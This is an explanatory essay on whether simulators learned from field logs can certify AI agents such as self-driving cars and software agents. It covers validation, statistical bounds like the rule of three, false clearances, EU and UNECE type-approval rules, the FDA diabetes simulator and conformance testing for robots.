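# Can simulators learned from field logs certify AI agents?

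## What certifying an agent in a simulator involves

A simulator is a program that imitates how a real system behaves, so that people can try something on the imitation first. Engineers have tested aircraft and cars this way for decades, and they now test AI agents this way too. An agent is any AI system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions that affect what happens next, such as a self-driving car, a robot arm, or a language model that changes bookings in an airline's software. People used to write simulators by hand, from physics and from rules about how traffic or software behaves. More recently, they have begun to train simulators on records of earlier operation.

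Suppose a company has a driving system and a simulator of this newer sort. The company draws 3,000 situations at random from the kinds its cars meet, runs the system through each, and records no crashes. A safety board must decide whether the system may drive on public roads. Whether the crash-free runs are sufficient evidence depends on how the company built the simulator and how strong a conclusion the board needs.

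The board's decision is a certification, meaning a judgment, based on stated evidence, that a system meets a safety requirement for a stated use. The evidence consists of verdicts. A verdict is the pass or fail that a test assigns to one run of the agent on one stated property, so the same run can pass on "no collision" and fail on "kept its distance from the cyclist". The verdicts apply to one policy, which is the rule, usually a trained model, that the agent uses to pick actions from what it observes. If the company retrains the policy next month, it will have a new agent, and the 3,000 verdicts will apply only to the old one.

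### Logs, loops and world models

Field logs record what a system observed in real operation, what it did and what followed. A robotaxi company's logs contain camera and laser recordings along with the steering and braking, while a software agent's logs contain its commands and their outputs. The logging policy is whoever or whatever chose the logged actions, such as human drivers or an earlier version of the software.

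The simplest way to use logs is an open-loop test, in which the agent's actions do not change what it sees next. The tester shows the policy each recorded frame in turn and compares its chosen action with what the human driver did. A policy that steers slightly too far left every second looks nearly perfect, because each new frame puts the car back in the middle of the lane. In a closed-loop test, the agent's actions do change what it sees next, so the same policy drifts into the oncoming lane. The survey *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026) sorts test platforms by this distinction. Static datasets serve open-loop tests, interactive simulators such as the hand-built CARLA serve closed-loop ones, and newer neural simulators are meant to provide interaction using recorded data. Most crashes result from sequences of actions, so a safety board wants closed-loop tests.

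A closed-loop test needs something to supply the consequences of each action. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (Yang, 2026) formalizes this. In the real environment, taking action *a* in state *s* leads to a next state drawn from a distribution T(*s*, *a*). T is unknown, so developers estimate it from logged trajectories. Yang's world model has three estimated parts: the dynamics T̂, a scoring rule R̂, and a distribution Ĝ over the tasks or situations that come up. If a failed run scores 1 and a passed run scores 0, the average score over real runs is the real failure rate, and the average over runs inside the model is the simulated failure rate.

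Each part can go wrong separately. A bad T̂ supplies the wrong consequence, and a bad R̂ marks a crash as a pass. Either error creates a fidelity gap, a difference between the agent's result in the simulator and the result it would get in the same situation in deployment. A bad Ĝ puts too many easy junctions in the test, which can make the average wrong even when every run is right.

Many researchers use "world model" more narrowly, for the dynamics alone. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a learned or partly learned model that predicts how the relevant parts of the environment will change, given the history and optionally candidate actions. The paper defines a learned simulator as a world model with an interface for repeatable runs, which lets a tester start it, feed it actions, read the results and start again.

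### Four ways to make a simulator from logs

In log replay, the tester puts the new policy in the logged car's place and lets all other traffic follow its recorded paths. If the policy drives exactly as the logged driver did, no simulator is more faithful. If it drives differently, the other traffic still moves as if the car were where the log had it. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ReactSim-Bench*, built 2,636 short scenarios in which the car turns, changes lane or brakes differently from the log, and replayed the surrounding traffic unchanged. In 83.46% of them, at least one recorded vehicle collided with the car. The researchers chose the scenarios to create conflict, so the figure doesn't estimate how often replay misleads in ordinary driving. To let the other vehicles react to the car, developers often use a learned behaviour model to drive them and keep only the map and starting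 positions from the log.

**Reconstructing the scene in 3D.** A driving policy that works from camera images needs new images whenever it leaves the recorded path. The survey *3D and 4D World Modeling* (2025) describes two techniques that simulators use to turn driving logs into navigable scenes. In neural radiance fields, a network stores the colour and density of every point in space. 3D Gaussian splatting builds the scene from many small translucent blobs. Software can then render the street from new positions, but it can't render parts of the scene that no camera recorded. *Point as Skeleton* (2026) describes such methods as most reliable near the logged trajectory, and the robotaxi company Waymo (2026) reports visual breakdowns when the simulated route differs too much from the original drive.

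**Generating video conditioned on actions.** A generative model produces the next images from the recent past and the agent's latest action. *Point as Skeleton* describes the loop in one such system, DriveArena: the driving agent receives generated images and returns a trajectory, the trajectory updates the positions of everything in the scene, and the generator draws the next images from the updated layout. Waymo's version, which produces laser-scanner data as well as camera images, is built on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind. Genie 3 had already learned from a very large and diverse set of videos, so Waymo's system can produce a tornado or an elephant that the company's cars never encountered. That breadth also makes gaps in the data harder to notice during testing. A reconstruction tends to smear where it lacks data, which a viewer can see, but a generator fills the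 gap with something plausible, and testers need a separate check to determine whether it is what would have happened.

**Having a language model write the tool responses.** A language model can write the replies that software agents need from terminals, databases and booking systems. In *ParaAgent* (2026), a rule-based component first checks that the requested tool exists and that the request has the right parameters. A language model fine-tuned on 241,949 real request-response pairs then writes the reply, and a cache stores replies for reuse. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team trained on more than 10 million interaction trajectories from seven kinds of environment, including terminals, web search and Android phones. Much of that data came from AI agents working through machine-written tasks, so the logging policy was a set of models. On the team's own benchmark, where another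 language model compares each predicted reply with the real one, the best simulator scored 58.71 out of 100.

That score measures the quality of replies, not whether verdicts are correct. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) came closer to what a tester needs by scoring the text returned to the agent separately from the state in which the action leaves the environment. The seven language models tested were given the current state, the agent's tool call and even the tool's source code. They got the resulting state right 99 to 100% of the time when the call changed nothing, but only 10 to 23% of the time when it changed something. In the state-changing cases, GPT-5.4 wrote exactly the right reply 75.7% of the time and got the state right 22.7% of the time.

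The scoring was harsh because it required an exact match, even on fields such as clock times that cannot be predicted from the inputs. The models also ran with reasoning switched off. Still, the pattern is awkward for certification. An agent could cancel a booking and read a correct confirmation while the simulated database still holds the booking, and a verdict based on the conversation would miss the error.

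Simulators also make the opposite error. *GlobeBench* (2026), summarising the error analysis by Liu and colleagues, mentions simulators that invent a rule violation and block an action the real environment would have accepted. This could fail a harmless agent, or clear a dangerous one if the invented rule happens to stop the harmful command.

### Verification, validation and accreditation

Simulation professionals have long used separate terms for the checks made before relying on a simulator for a decision. The US Department of Defense (DoD, 2024) gives current official definitions in its Instruction 5000.61. Verification determines whether the simulator matches its developer's description and specifications. Validation determines how accurately it represents the real world for a specific intended use. Accreditation is the official acceptance of the simulator for a specific purpose by a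 named person or organisation with the authority to give it. DoD calls accreditation a "certification", which invites confusion because it applies to the simulator rather than the agent. A board can accredit a simulator and then refuse to certify an agent based on its results in that simulator.

A simulator can pass verification and still be useless, because verification checks only whether the program matches its specification. If the specification requires that pedestrians never step off the kerb, a program in which they never do will pass, even though real pedestrians do.

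Intended use is central to these definitions because a simulation model is valid only for a particular purpose, as the operations researcher Robert Sargent argues in *An Introductory Tutorial on Verification and Validation of Simulation Models* (2015). People who want to use a model for several questions must establish its validity for each one, and a model may be valid under one set of conditions and invalid under another. Sargent also wants them to state the accuracy they need before development starts or very early in it, so that they don't settle afterwards for whatever accuracy they happened to get.

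Results from learned simulators support his point. On the Qwen Team's benchmark, the highest score among the team's own models was 68.49 for software engineering environments, and no model scored above 37.82 for web search. In driving, a popular benchmark called the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge lets the simulator control every vehicle, including the one that would normally be under test, and scores how closely the traffic resembles the log. Zhang and colleagues point out that this makes the simulator's job easier, because it can coordinate all the cars to avoid one another. A good score is evidence that the traffic looks realistic, but it doesn't show how the traffic will respond to a car driven by someone else's software.

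In Sargent's procedure, experts also read a model's equations or flowchart and judge whether they are reasonable before anyone runs it, a step that is mostly impossible with learned simulators. He assumes that a simulation model is structural, containing the logical and causal relationships of the real system, unlike an empirical model, which people develop purely from data. Experts cannot review a video generator's weights this way. They can still review parts of a hybrid, such as the rule-based component in *ParaAgent*, which anyone can verify line by line, but they must validate the learned part almost entirely by comparing its outputs with reality. That comparison covers only the conditions tested, and Sargent warns that even a structural model that is sufficiently accurate under many conditions is not guaranteed to be valid throughout its intended domain.

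Zou (2026) raises a related worry about causation in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*. A predictive model may learn that poor visibility goes together with more collisions, but a safety case has to establish what happens to this car when visibility drops. The two can differ if, for example, the drivers in the logs slowed down in fog. The logs may then contain few foggy crashes, and a simulator that learned this pattern but not the reason for it could make fog look safe for a car that does not slow down.

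The equations in hand-written simulators also leave things out, so these simulators aren't automatically the safe choice. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (Liu and David, 2026) lists friction, lighting changes, noise and sensor delays among the usual omissions. Yang argues that a model learned from real data can capture complications that engineers never thought to write down. That may well be right, but someone has to show it for each use, and the tools for this are immature. Liu and David find no standard benchmark for whether simulated data is representative, and they note that summary statistics can agree while the underlying distributions differ.

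Sargent considers it usually better for the model's users or an independent third party to judge the model than for the development team to do so. Learned simulators add another reason for this, because developers often train the agent inside the same model they want to test it in. Wang and colleagues conclude that a model which trains a policy "cannot by itself certify it", because training has already fitted the policy to the model's errors, which a test would need to expose. Where the law requires approval, regulators add credibility requirements.

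### Three claims a board might want to make

We can't judge whether a simulator is valid for a purpose until that purpose is stated. Safety tests have roughly three possible purposes, and each requires more of the simulator than the one before.

The weakest claim is a ranking, such as that agent A is safer than agent B. A simulator can be badly wrong about both agents and still rank them correctly. If it gives failure rates of 1% and 2% when the rates on the road would be 3% and 6%, the order is still right. The ranking becomes unreliable when the simulator's errors depend on the agent, for example when B drives much as the logged drivers did and A does not. Comparisons between two simulators usually support a ranking at most. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes a comparison in which the testers switch the source of the camera images between a reconstruction-based simulator and a generative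 one, and keep the rest of the test system fixed. If two simulators put a set of policies in the same order, that is mild evidence for the order, since neither result comes from real driving. Even if the ranking is correct, both agents may be unfit to drive.

A stronger claim is that the agent will fail at about rate *r*. The size of the simulator's errors matters for this claim, though they may still cancel. Suppose that in 10,000 cases the simulator shows 100 failures and reality would also produce 100, but in entirely different cases. The estimated rate is exactly right, but the simulator has missed every real failure. That might be acceptable to an insurer pricing this one agent, but not to an engineer who wants to fix the failures or to anyone hoping that the errors will cancel as well for the next agent.

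The strongest claim is that the failure rate lies below a stated limit, which is how people tend to write safety requirements. An estimate that is right on average does not establish this claim. The board needs an upper bound on the failure rate, holding with stated confidence after allowing for both chance variation in the sample of runs and errors in the simulator.

### What 3,000 clean runs establish

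Consider matched cases, where the same agent faces the same situation once in the simulator and once in reality. Every real failure falls into one of two groups. Either the simulator failed that case too, or the simulator passed it. There cannot be more real failures of the first sort than there are simulated failures altogether. The others are false clearances: cases that pass in the simulator and fail in deployment. Adding the two gives

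P(real failure) ≤ P(simulated failure) + P(simulated pass) × P(real failure given simulated pass).

The last factor is the false-clearance rate, the share of simulator passes that would fail on the road. Suppose an agent fails 0.1% of cases in the simulator and the false-clearance rate is 2%. Of 100,000 cases, 100 fail in simulation and 99,900 pass, and 1,998 of those passes are false clearances. The number of real failures is then between 1,998, if all 100 simulated failures are false alarms, and 2,098, if none are. The real failure rate is therefore about twenty times the simulated one, and nearly all the real failures are false clearances.

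The company in the example saw no failures in 3,000 simulated runs, but the simulated failure rate could still be above zero. If that rate were *p* and the runs were independent, the chance of *n* runs in a row without a failure would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 3,000 runs, it gives a rate of 0.1%. At any higher rate, the chance of seeing no failures would be below about 5%, so the board can say with 95% confidence that the agent fails in at most about 0.1% of *simulated* cases.

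Even this bound holds only under conditions that are easy to break. The company must have drawn the situations from the mix that the claim is about and must not have tuned the policy on the same runs. The runs must be independent. If the 3,000 runs are 300 situations with ten near-identical repeats each, the bound is closer to 1%.

The 3,000 runs can't be used to estimate the false-clearance rate, because they contain no real outcomes. Running three million cases instead would lower the bound on simulated failures to 0.0001%, but with 2% false clearance the upper bound on real failures would still be 2%. Waymo reports billions of simulated miles and nearly 200 million autonomous miles on the road. The road miles are more useful here because only real driving can expose a false clearance.

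The same rule of three shows how much real testing is needed to bound the false-clearance rate. Suppose the company takes 150 situations that the agent passed in simulation, repeats them on a test track faithful enough to stand in for the road, and sees no failures. That bounds the false-clearance rate at about 2%. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take 3,000 real runs without a failure, but that many failure-free runs on randomly drawn situations would bound the real failure rate at 0.1% directly, without the simulator. So if the simulator is to save any real testing on the strongest claim, the company must learn about its false clearances from something that takes less testing than new trials of each agent. The obvious source is experience with earlier agents in the same simulator. Whether their false-clearance rate applies to a new agent depends on how similarly it behaves, and becomes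 doubtful when the new agent takes actions that rarely appear in the logs.

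## What regulators accept from simulators

Vehicle regulators make the safety board's decision in practice, and they have written detailed rules on when a simulator may inform it. In the European Union, a national authority must approve each new type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it, a procedure called type approval. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the conditions for type approval of vehicles that drive themselves in a predefined area, on a fixed route between two hubs, or in a car park.

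The regulation gives one death per ten million hours of operation as an example of an acceptable risk. By the rule of three, a manufacturer would need 30 million hours of road testing without a death to support that figure. Waymo's nearly 200 million autonomous miles come to about 10 million hours at 20 miles an hour, a third of what would be needed. Simulated tests are cheaper, run faster than real time and endanger nobody, as Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues (2024) note in *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426*, a non-binding guide from the Commission's science service. But running more simulated hours can't reveal whether the simulator is wrongly clearing unsafe cars, so the regulation puts conditions on the simulator as well as on the car.

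### The evidence behind an EU approval

Those conditions have not changed since 2022. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended the regulation in March 2026, mainly to add rules for automated valet parking, but did not change the simulation provisions.

The regulation's term for a set of linked simulation programs is a virtual toolchain. A manufacturer that wants to use one must submit a "simulation handbook" showing that it is credible, meaning that people have good grounds to rely on its results. The handbook has to cover seven matters:

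1. Version control. The manufacturer keeps every version of the toolchain that produced data for certification, and can trace each result to the version and settings behind it.
2. People. The manufacturer shows that the teams who validate the simulator, and those who run tests in it, have the necessary training. If part of the toolchain comes from a supplier, the manufacturer explains why it trusts that part.
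3. Data. The manufacturer documents the data it used to validate the models, shows that they cover the functions it wants to simulate, and explains how it fitted the models to data. If a model has a random element, the manufacturer must report the variance and be able to repeat a run exactly.
4. Scope and limits. The handbook states the purpose of the tests, the modelling assumptions, the sources of uncertainty, and why the tolerated difference from reality is acceptable for that purpose. It also rates how critical each tool is, from the harm an error could do and the influence of the simulated results on the driving system. Less critical tools can escape the full assessment.
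5. Verification. The manufacturer tests the code for flaws, estimates numerical errors such as rounding, and carries out a sensitivity analysis, which varies inputs and parameters to find the ones that most affect the result.
6. Validation. The manufacturer picks measures such as position, speed or the moment of braking, sets a threshold for agreement with real measurements, and shows that the simulator meets it. The scenarios must cover as much as possible of the conditions in which the manufacturer will use the simulator.
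7. Uncertainty. The manufacturer estimates the uncertainty in the inputs, the parameters and the structure of the model, works out the combined effect on the results, and adds safety margins where needed.

A successful assessment defines the "envelope" within which the manufacturer may use the toolchain. The idea also applies well to learned simulators, whose operating envelope is the range of conditions, agent actions and run lengths for which the developer claims that the verdicts hold.

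The regulation sets no numerical threshold for agreement between simulator and reality. Ciuffo and colleagues explain that toolchains vary too much for any set of thresholds to be meaningful for all of them. That seems right, but it means the manufacturer proposes its own threshold, and the value of the validation then depends on how hard the authority challenges that proposal.

The authority, or a testing body acting for it, assesses the handbook and can choose to run physical tests to check the complete toolchain. The European Commission requires assessors to be competent in two vehicle safety standards, one on hazards caused by faults and the other on hazards that arise without a fault, and to understand the link with cybersecurity, but it does not list machine learning or statistics. An authority's ability to spot a bad learned simulator may therefore depend on whether its staff happen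 to know those subjects.

### Physical tests and reports from the road

Simulation can support an approval, but the approval "may not be based solely on computer simulations". The authority must conduct or witness a minimum set of physical tests, except any that don't apply to the vehicle's intended operating conditions. On a track, the car has to keep its lane for at least five minutes, avoid a pedestrian crossing at 5 km/h and a cyclist crossing at 15 km/h, and deal with a stationary obstacle that appears when the car ahead swerves. On the road, it has to handle junctions, roundabouts and roadworks. The authority chooses the combinations of speeds, targets and road curvature, and can add its own scenarios.

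These tests would expose a car that can't do the basics, but they can't establish that its failure rate is low. Even 100 runs without a failure would leave an upper bound of about 3% on that rate, and only for situations like the staged ones. For conditions that nobody tests physically, the manufacturer must convince the authority by other means that the car drives safely, and much of that evidence is likely to come from simulation.

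If the manufacturer repeated each track run in the simulator, the authority could also compare the paired results to estimate the false-clearance rate. Physical checks of the toolchain are optional, so an authority can approve a car without making that comparison itself.

Some false clearances will be discovered only after approval. The manufacturer must notify the authorities of any serious crash without delay, report certain other events within a month and submit a full report every year. In the annual report, it must show, among other things, that the car's record is consistent with the safety performance assessed before launch. A run of crashes in situations that the simulator had cleared would be inconsistent with that assessment.

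This check is slow for rare events. Under the EU's small-series scheme, manufacturers can register at most 1,500 vehicles of a type per year. A fleet of 1,500 cars, each driving 4,000 hours a year, would need five years to accumulate 30 million hours. The cap does limit how many people a wrongly cleared system can harm in the meantime. Near misses and minor collisions, which are more common than deaths, would give an earlier warning.

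### The UN rules of June 2026

Other countries are moving to a similar system. The vehicle standards forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) approved the first global rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026 (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The forum put the rules into two documents because its members belong to two different treaties.

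UN Regulation No. 185, which is for countries that recognise one another's approvals, can't take effect before the end of January 2027. The United Nations (2026) notified the member countries of the draft on 30 July. Under the treaty behind the regulation, the draft becomes binding only if no more than a fifth of them object within six months. UN News expected the new rules to enter into force in about a month, which is too early for this regulation.

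Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under the other treaty, to which the United States belongs. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the US road safety agency, each signatory is expected to start adopting such a regulation into its national rules, in whole or in part. A country that decides it can't must explain why in writing.

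Both sets of rules require the manufacturer to produce a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe for a stated use. The manufacturer must also run an audited safety management system and monitor its vehicles after launch. According to the session report published with UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026), Japan's co-chair of the drafting group told the forum in March 2026 that the rules rely more on these elements than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. A simulator result therefore counts only as evidence for a particular claim in the safety case, and the assessor must judge whether it supports that claim.

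Simulators have to meet credibility criteria here too. In *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley reports that under the draft, manufacturers must understand a toolchain's limitations as well as its results, and authorities may require audits, demonstrations or more testing. Assessors also run their own confirmatory tests. In a proposal for the official guidance (2026), the European Commission suggests that these tests may also be virtual, provided they stay within the toolchain's scope and capability. If the manufacturer has defined those limits too broadly, the assessor's virtual test will repeat the mistake.

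Regulation No. 185 also requires the manufacturer to set out the methods, metrics and targets it used to decide that its test scenarios cover the intended operating conditions. Assessors then check whether the virtual, track and road tests are sufficient together. *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes the relevant paragraphs. It was written by Foretellix, which sells software for measuring test coverage.

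With a learned simulator, a manufacturer could meet a target of this kind without the data to support it. A generator can cover icy streets in the test plan by putting ice on every street. But how realistically the simulated car slides depends on how well the field logs cover the situations and actions that the agent under test will produce. If the logs contain no hard braking on ice, adding more icy scenarios to the plan won't make the simulated braking more accurate.

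The EU's credibility provisions do not mention learned or generative simulators. Neither does the summary of the new global regulation in UNECE's *ADS* (2026), nor the summary of the draft guidance, although the guidance includes material on simulation credibility. The summaries are weaker evidence than the EU text because they may omit clauses. The guidance is unfinished, and the forum will consider adopting it in March 2027, according to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026).

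Regulators have begun to discuss learned models inside the car. In October 2026 Japan proposed a review of the rules for end-to-end driving systems, in which one AI model does everything from perception to decision. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rule-making, Japan is concerned that people can't easily see how such a system reaches a decision, reproduce its behaviour or find the root cause of an accident. These concerns apply equally to a neural-network simulator. The European Commission submitted a separate paper that month on the next phase of the credibility and testing rules, so the drafters could also address simulators in that phase.

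Regulators are taking the same approach in other vehicle rules. The United Nations regulation on driver control assistance systems, which help a driver who remains responsible for the car, already has an annex on the credibility of virtual toolchains. UNECE's *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026) reports that most participants at a May 2026 workshop on extending virtual testing further wanted to start from the text of the automated driving rules. If that text leaves out learned simulators, rules based on it may leave them out too.

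### A simulator in place of animal trials

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) went further in one respect and let a simulator replace a whole stage of testing. In an "artificial pancreas" for people with type 1 diabetes, an algorithm reads a glucose sensor and sets the dose of an insulin pump. Too much insulin can kill, so developers needed evidence from animal trials before they tried an algorithm on people. In January 2008 the FDA accepted a simulator from the universities of Virginia and Padova as a substitute for those trials.

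*In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues, 2009) describes the system, which contains 300 virtual patients, divided equally among adults, adolescents and children. The virtual patients are based on data from real people and span the variation in metabolism found among people with type 1 diabetes. The program also imitates the errors of particular glucose sensors and the dosing of particular pumps. The algorithm under test runs in a closed loop with a virtual patient.

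Human trials were still necessary. Good simulator results could help a developer get permission to start one, under medical supervision, but could not get the device onto the market. The simulator was an alternative to animal tests, which only approximate how a human patient would respond. To be worth accepting, it had to screen out bad algorithms at least as well as those tests did. A driving simulator used for approval has to meet a much harder standard because it replaces driving on real roads.

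The accepted version still had a weakness in how it modeled low blood glucose, which is dangerous. In *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator*, Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues (2014) revised this part in response to new research and found that the new version described low-glucose episodes better. They could fix this part alone because the simulator consists of equations for identifiable processes in the body. They changed the equation for glucose use at low levels and added others for the hormone glucagon. A developer who finds a comparable error in a video generator usually has to retrain the model and then check that retraining hasn't made it worse elsewhere.

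### Stanford's proposal to oversee the learned environment

Some policy researchers want regulators to oversee the validity of learned environments as a separate issue. *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era*, an issue brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, makes this argument, and Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment* summarises it. AI policy has so far dealt mostly with the content that systems generate and the actions they are allowed to take. World models add a third concern because developers may train and certify many systems in the same one. An error in that model, which the brief describes as "a counterfeit of physical reality that can look flawless while being wrong", can then affect them all.

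The Stanford Law post turns this into duties within a framework of principles for AI developers and deployers. The duty to validate would depend on the intended use, beginning when a model's outputs move physical equipment, inform a safety decision or support a certification. The deployer would have to validate the environment before anyone trusts the system, test how well performance transfers to real conditions, and make sure the system behaves safely in conditions the environment left out or got wrong. The deployer would also have to keep a record linking the system's actions to the simulator version, and protect the training data against deliberate corruption.

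For cars, EU law already requires much of this, including validation for a stated purpose and a record of versions. The point about corrupted data is an addition, because the EU's credibility provisions do not cover sabotage. Someone who planted false records in the logs could make a dangerous manoeuvre look harmless in every later test. The proposal would also cover agents outside vehicle law, such as a software agent that changes airline bookings. Its main weakness is that it sets no accuracy threshold and gives no method for measuring accuracy, so a board that adopted it would know what to ask the developer but not which answers to accept.

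### Which checks assume parts that people can inspect

The EU's definitions don't rule out a learned simulator. The European Commission defines a model parameter as a value that people can't observe directly and have to infer from data, and calibration as adjusting such values to get closer agreement with reality. Under those definitions, a neural network's weights are parameters and training is a form of calibration. A manufacturer may validate its models of the road, the sensors and the vehicle against reality one by one, or it may validate the integrated system. A company whose generator produces road, weather and traffic together could validate the integrated system.

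The record-keeping steps carry over to learned simulators with some extra work. To repeat a run exactly, the developer can store the model's weights and the starting value of the random number generator, though this is harder if an outside supplier hosts and updates the model. The clause on suppliers would matter a good deal to a company like Waymo, whose simulator is built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3. The company would have to explain why it trusts a model whose training data it may not be able to review in full.

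Verification is harder. In a hand-written simulator, a tyre's grip on a wet road is a number in an equation. An engineer can check the code that uses it, compare the result with an exact solution, measure the number on a track and vary it to see how much the stopping distance changes. In a video generator, no one can point to where grip is stored. The car slows down roughly as cars did in the training data. The stopping distance can be wrong even if the code is flawless, and an engineer learns nothing useful about wet roads by changing one weight among billions. Testers can still vary inputs such as the car's speed or the amount of rain. This is a worthwhile part of a sensitivity analysis, but it gives them results only for the inputs they try.

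That limitation defeats much of the purpose of verification, which under the regulation is to provide assurance about inputs that nobody can test. An engineer who has a sound braking equation and has measured stopping distances at 50 and 70 km/h has good reason to trust the equation's answer at 60. A learned model may well be right at 60 too, especially if the logs contain plenty of braking at similar speeds, but the manufacturer has to show this by comparing the model with more real data. The manufacturer is therefore left with validation, which Ciuffo and colleagues consider insufficient on its own even for conventional toolchains, because it covers a limited range and real data are hard to obtain.

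The uncertainty step still partly applies. Nobody can give a meaningful confidence interval for each of a billion weights, but a developer can train several models on the same logs and use the differences between their predictions as a rough measure of uncertainty. The regulation suggests comparing different modelling approaches where possible. If a 3D reconstruction and a video generator give different results for whether the car stops in time, at least one of them is wrong. Matching results may still share an error, particularly if both simulators depend on logs with the same gap.

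An authority could compensate by approving the agent for a narrower range of operating conditions and requiring more matched tests. It would also need a defensible way to bound the difference between simulated and real results. Control engineers have formal methods for this for some physical systems. The simplest legal change would be to require physical tests of the toolchain whenever it contains a learned model. The authority should choose many of those tests from cases where the agent acts differently from the logged drivers.

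## Measuring the gap for physical controllers

Engineers working on cyber-physical systems, which are machines controlled by software, have tried to prove that their simulators are valid. They typically show that if the simulator and the machine never differ by more than a certain limit, then a good enough result in the simulator implies a pass on the machine. The algebra usually takes a few lines, and most of the effort goes into showing that the difference stays within that limit.

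### Conformance and safety margins

*Conformance Testing as Falsification for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Abbas, Hoxha and colleagues, 2014) defines conformance as closeness between the outputs of two systems. The tester starts both systems in the same condition, gives them the same inputs and records their outputs. The two runs are close if, for every moment in one, there is a moment in the other at most τ seconds earlier or later at which the outputs differ by at most ε. The systems conform if this holds for every starting condition and every input. Without the allowance of τ seconds, a model that changes gear a fraction of a second late would show a large error for that moment, even if it were right about everything else.

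Engineers can't always test a machine directly against its requirements without using a model, according to Abbas and colleagues, some of whom worked at Toyota. They may see little of a bought-in component's internal behaviour, and much of what they expect from a complex machine is never written down. If the machine stays close to a trusted model, it also shares the model's good behaviour that nobody wrote down. Engineers can also reuse the result. UnCoVerCPS's *Report on Conformance Testing in the Development Process* (2018) points out that once a model's conformance is proven, any verification method can use it, whether engineers apply the method before deployment or the controller applies it while running.

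Suppose a car must always stay at least 2.0 m from the car ahead. In a simulated run the smallest gap is 2.5 m, and the simulator conforms to the real car with ε = 0.3 m. Setting timing aside, the real gap is at most 0.3 m smaller than the simulated one, so it is always at least 2.2 m and the real run passes. A run with a simulated minimum of 2.1 m would also pass in the simulator, but the real gap could be as small as 1.8 m. A safety board therefore needs the simulated distance as well as the verdict, and should rely only on runs that clear the requirement by at least ε, because none of those is a false clearance as long as the bound holds.

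In this example, a time shift does not affect the guaranteed gap if the engineers compared the gap itself, since its minimum is the same whenever it occurs. If they compared only the tested car's position, a shift of 0.05 seconds would reduce the guaranteed gap from 2.2 m to 1.2 m, because the car ahead covers 1 m in that time at 20 m/s. For requirements with deadlines, *Formal property verification in a conformance testing framework* (Abbas, Mittelmann and Fainekos, 2014) derives rules that make this kind of adjustment automatically. They rewrite a requirement that the original model meets, written in a formal language for statements about time, into a weaker one that the derived system is sure to meet.

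The tester still has to find ε. Abbas, Hoxha and colleagues use a program that searches for a starting condition and an input that make the two systems behave differently. Finding such a case is useful for debugging, but they describe the search as a best effort with only probabilistic guarantees, so failing to find one doesn't prove conformance. In their running example, a fuel controller, both systems are computer models, so each comparison takes little effort. When one of the systems is a physical robot, the tester needs a method that gives a definite answer after a fixed number of trials.

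### Sampling the error of a single step

*Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (Akella, Ubellacker and Ames, 2022) compares a robot with its model one step at a time. The researchers give the robot a command in some state and record where it ends up after one step. They then give the model the same state and command and record its prediction. The distance between the two results is the one-step gap for that state and command. A real robot has many joints and motors that a simple model leaves out, so one function reduces the robot's state to the quantities in the model, and another turns the model's command into motor commands.

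The researchers repeat this for N randomly drawn pairs of state and command, and keep the largest gap they see. They call it Λ. Some untested pairs will have a larger gap, so the question is how many. Suppose the board can tolerate a share ε of pairs above the bound, where ε is now a probability and no longer a distance. Λ is too small only if all N draws missed the worst ε of pairs, and the chance of that is (1 − ε)^N. To keep this chance at or below δ, the tester needs

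(1 − ε)^N ≤ δ, which means N ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε).

For ε = 1% and δ = 5%, the right-hand side is 298.1, so 299 samples are enough. The tester can then say with 95% confidence that Λ covers at least 99% of the pairs that this sampling procedure would produce. This is the rule of three again, applied to the simulator's errors instead of the agent's failures.

These real tests send the robot random commands instead of using a controller, so Λ describes the robot and its model regardless of which policy later drives them. Once Λ is measured, a developer can try one controller after another in simulation without going back to the hardware, whereas false-clearance trials would require new hardware runs for each agent.

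Akella and colleagues add a random disturbance of size up to Λ to the model at every step, then run the controller in this modified simulator. By the same sampling argument, if they score the safety of 300 random simulated runs, they can be 95% confident that at least 99% of such runs would score no lower than the lowest of the 300.

They tried the method on a four-legged robot and on the small wheeled robots of the Robotarium, an arena at Georgia Tech that researchers can use remotely. They modeled both kinds of robot as a unicycle, which moves forward at a commanded speed and turns at a commanded rate. On the Robotarium they recorded 2,400 transitions and calculated a Λ of 0.198 from the first 600. By the formula, this value should cover 99.5% of gaps with 95% confidence, and the full set of 2,400 was consistent with that. For the four-legged robot they recorded only 100 transitions, enough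 for 97% coverage at the same confidence.

The task was to reach a goal without hitting obstacles, three of which were moving robots in the Robotarium tests. The researchers tested at least ten sets of controllers in simulation before finding one for each machine that succeeded at least 99% of the time. These two then passed every hardware test, 40 on the Robotarium and 10 on the four-legged robot. The results are encouraging, but 40 successes alone only put the failure rate below about 7%, and 10 put it below about 26%. The evidence for a 99% success rate on the real machines therefore depends on the simulator.

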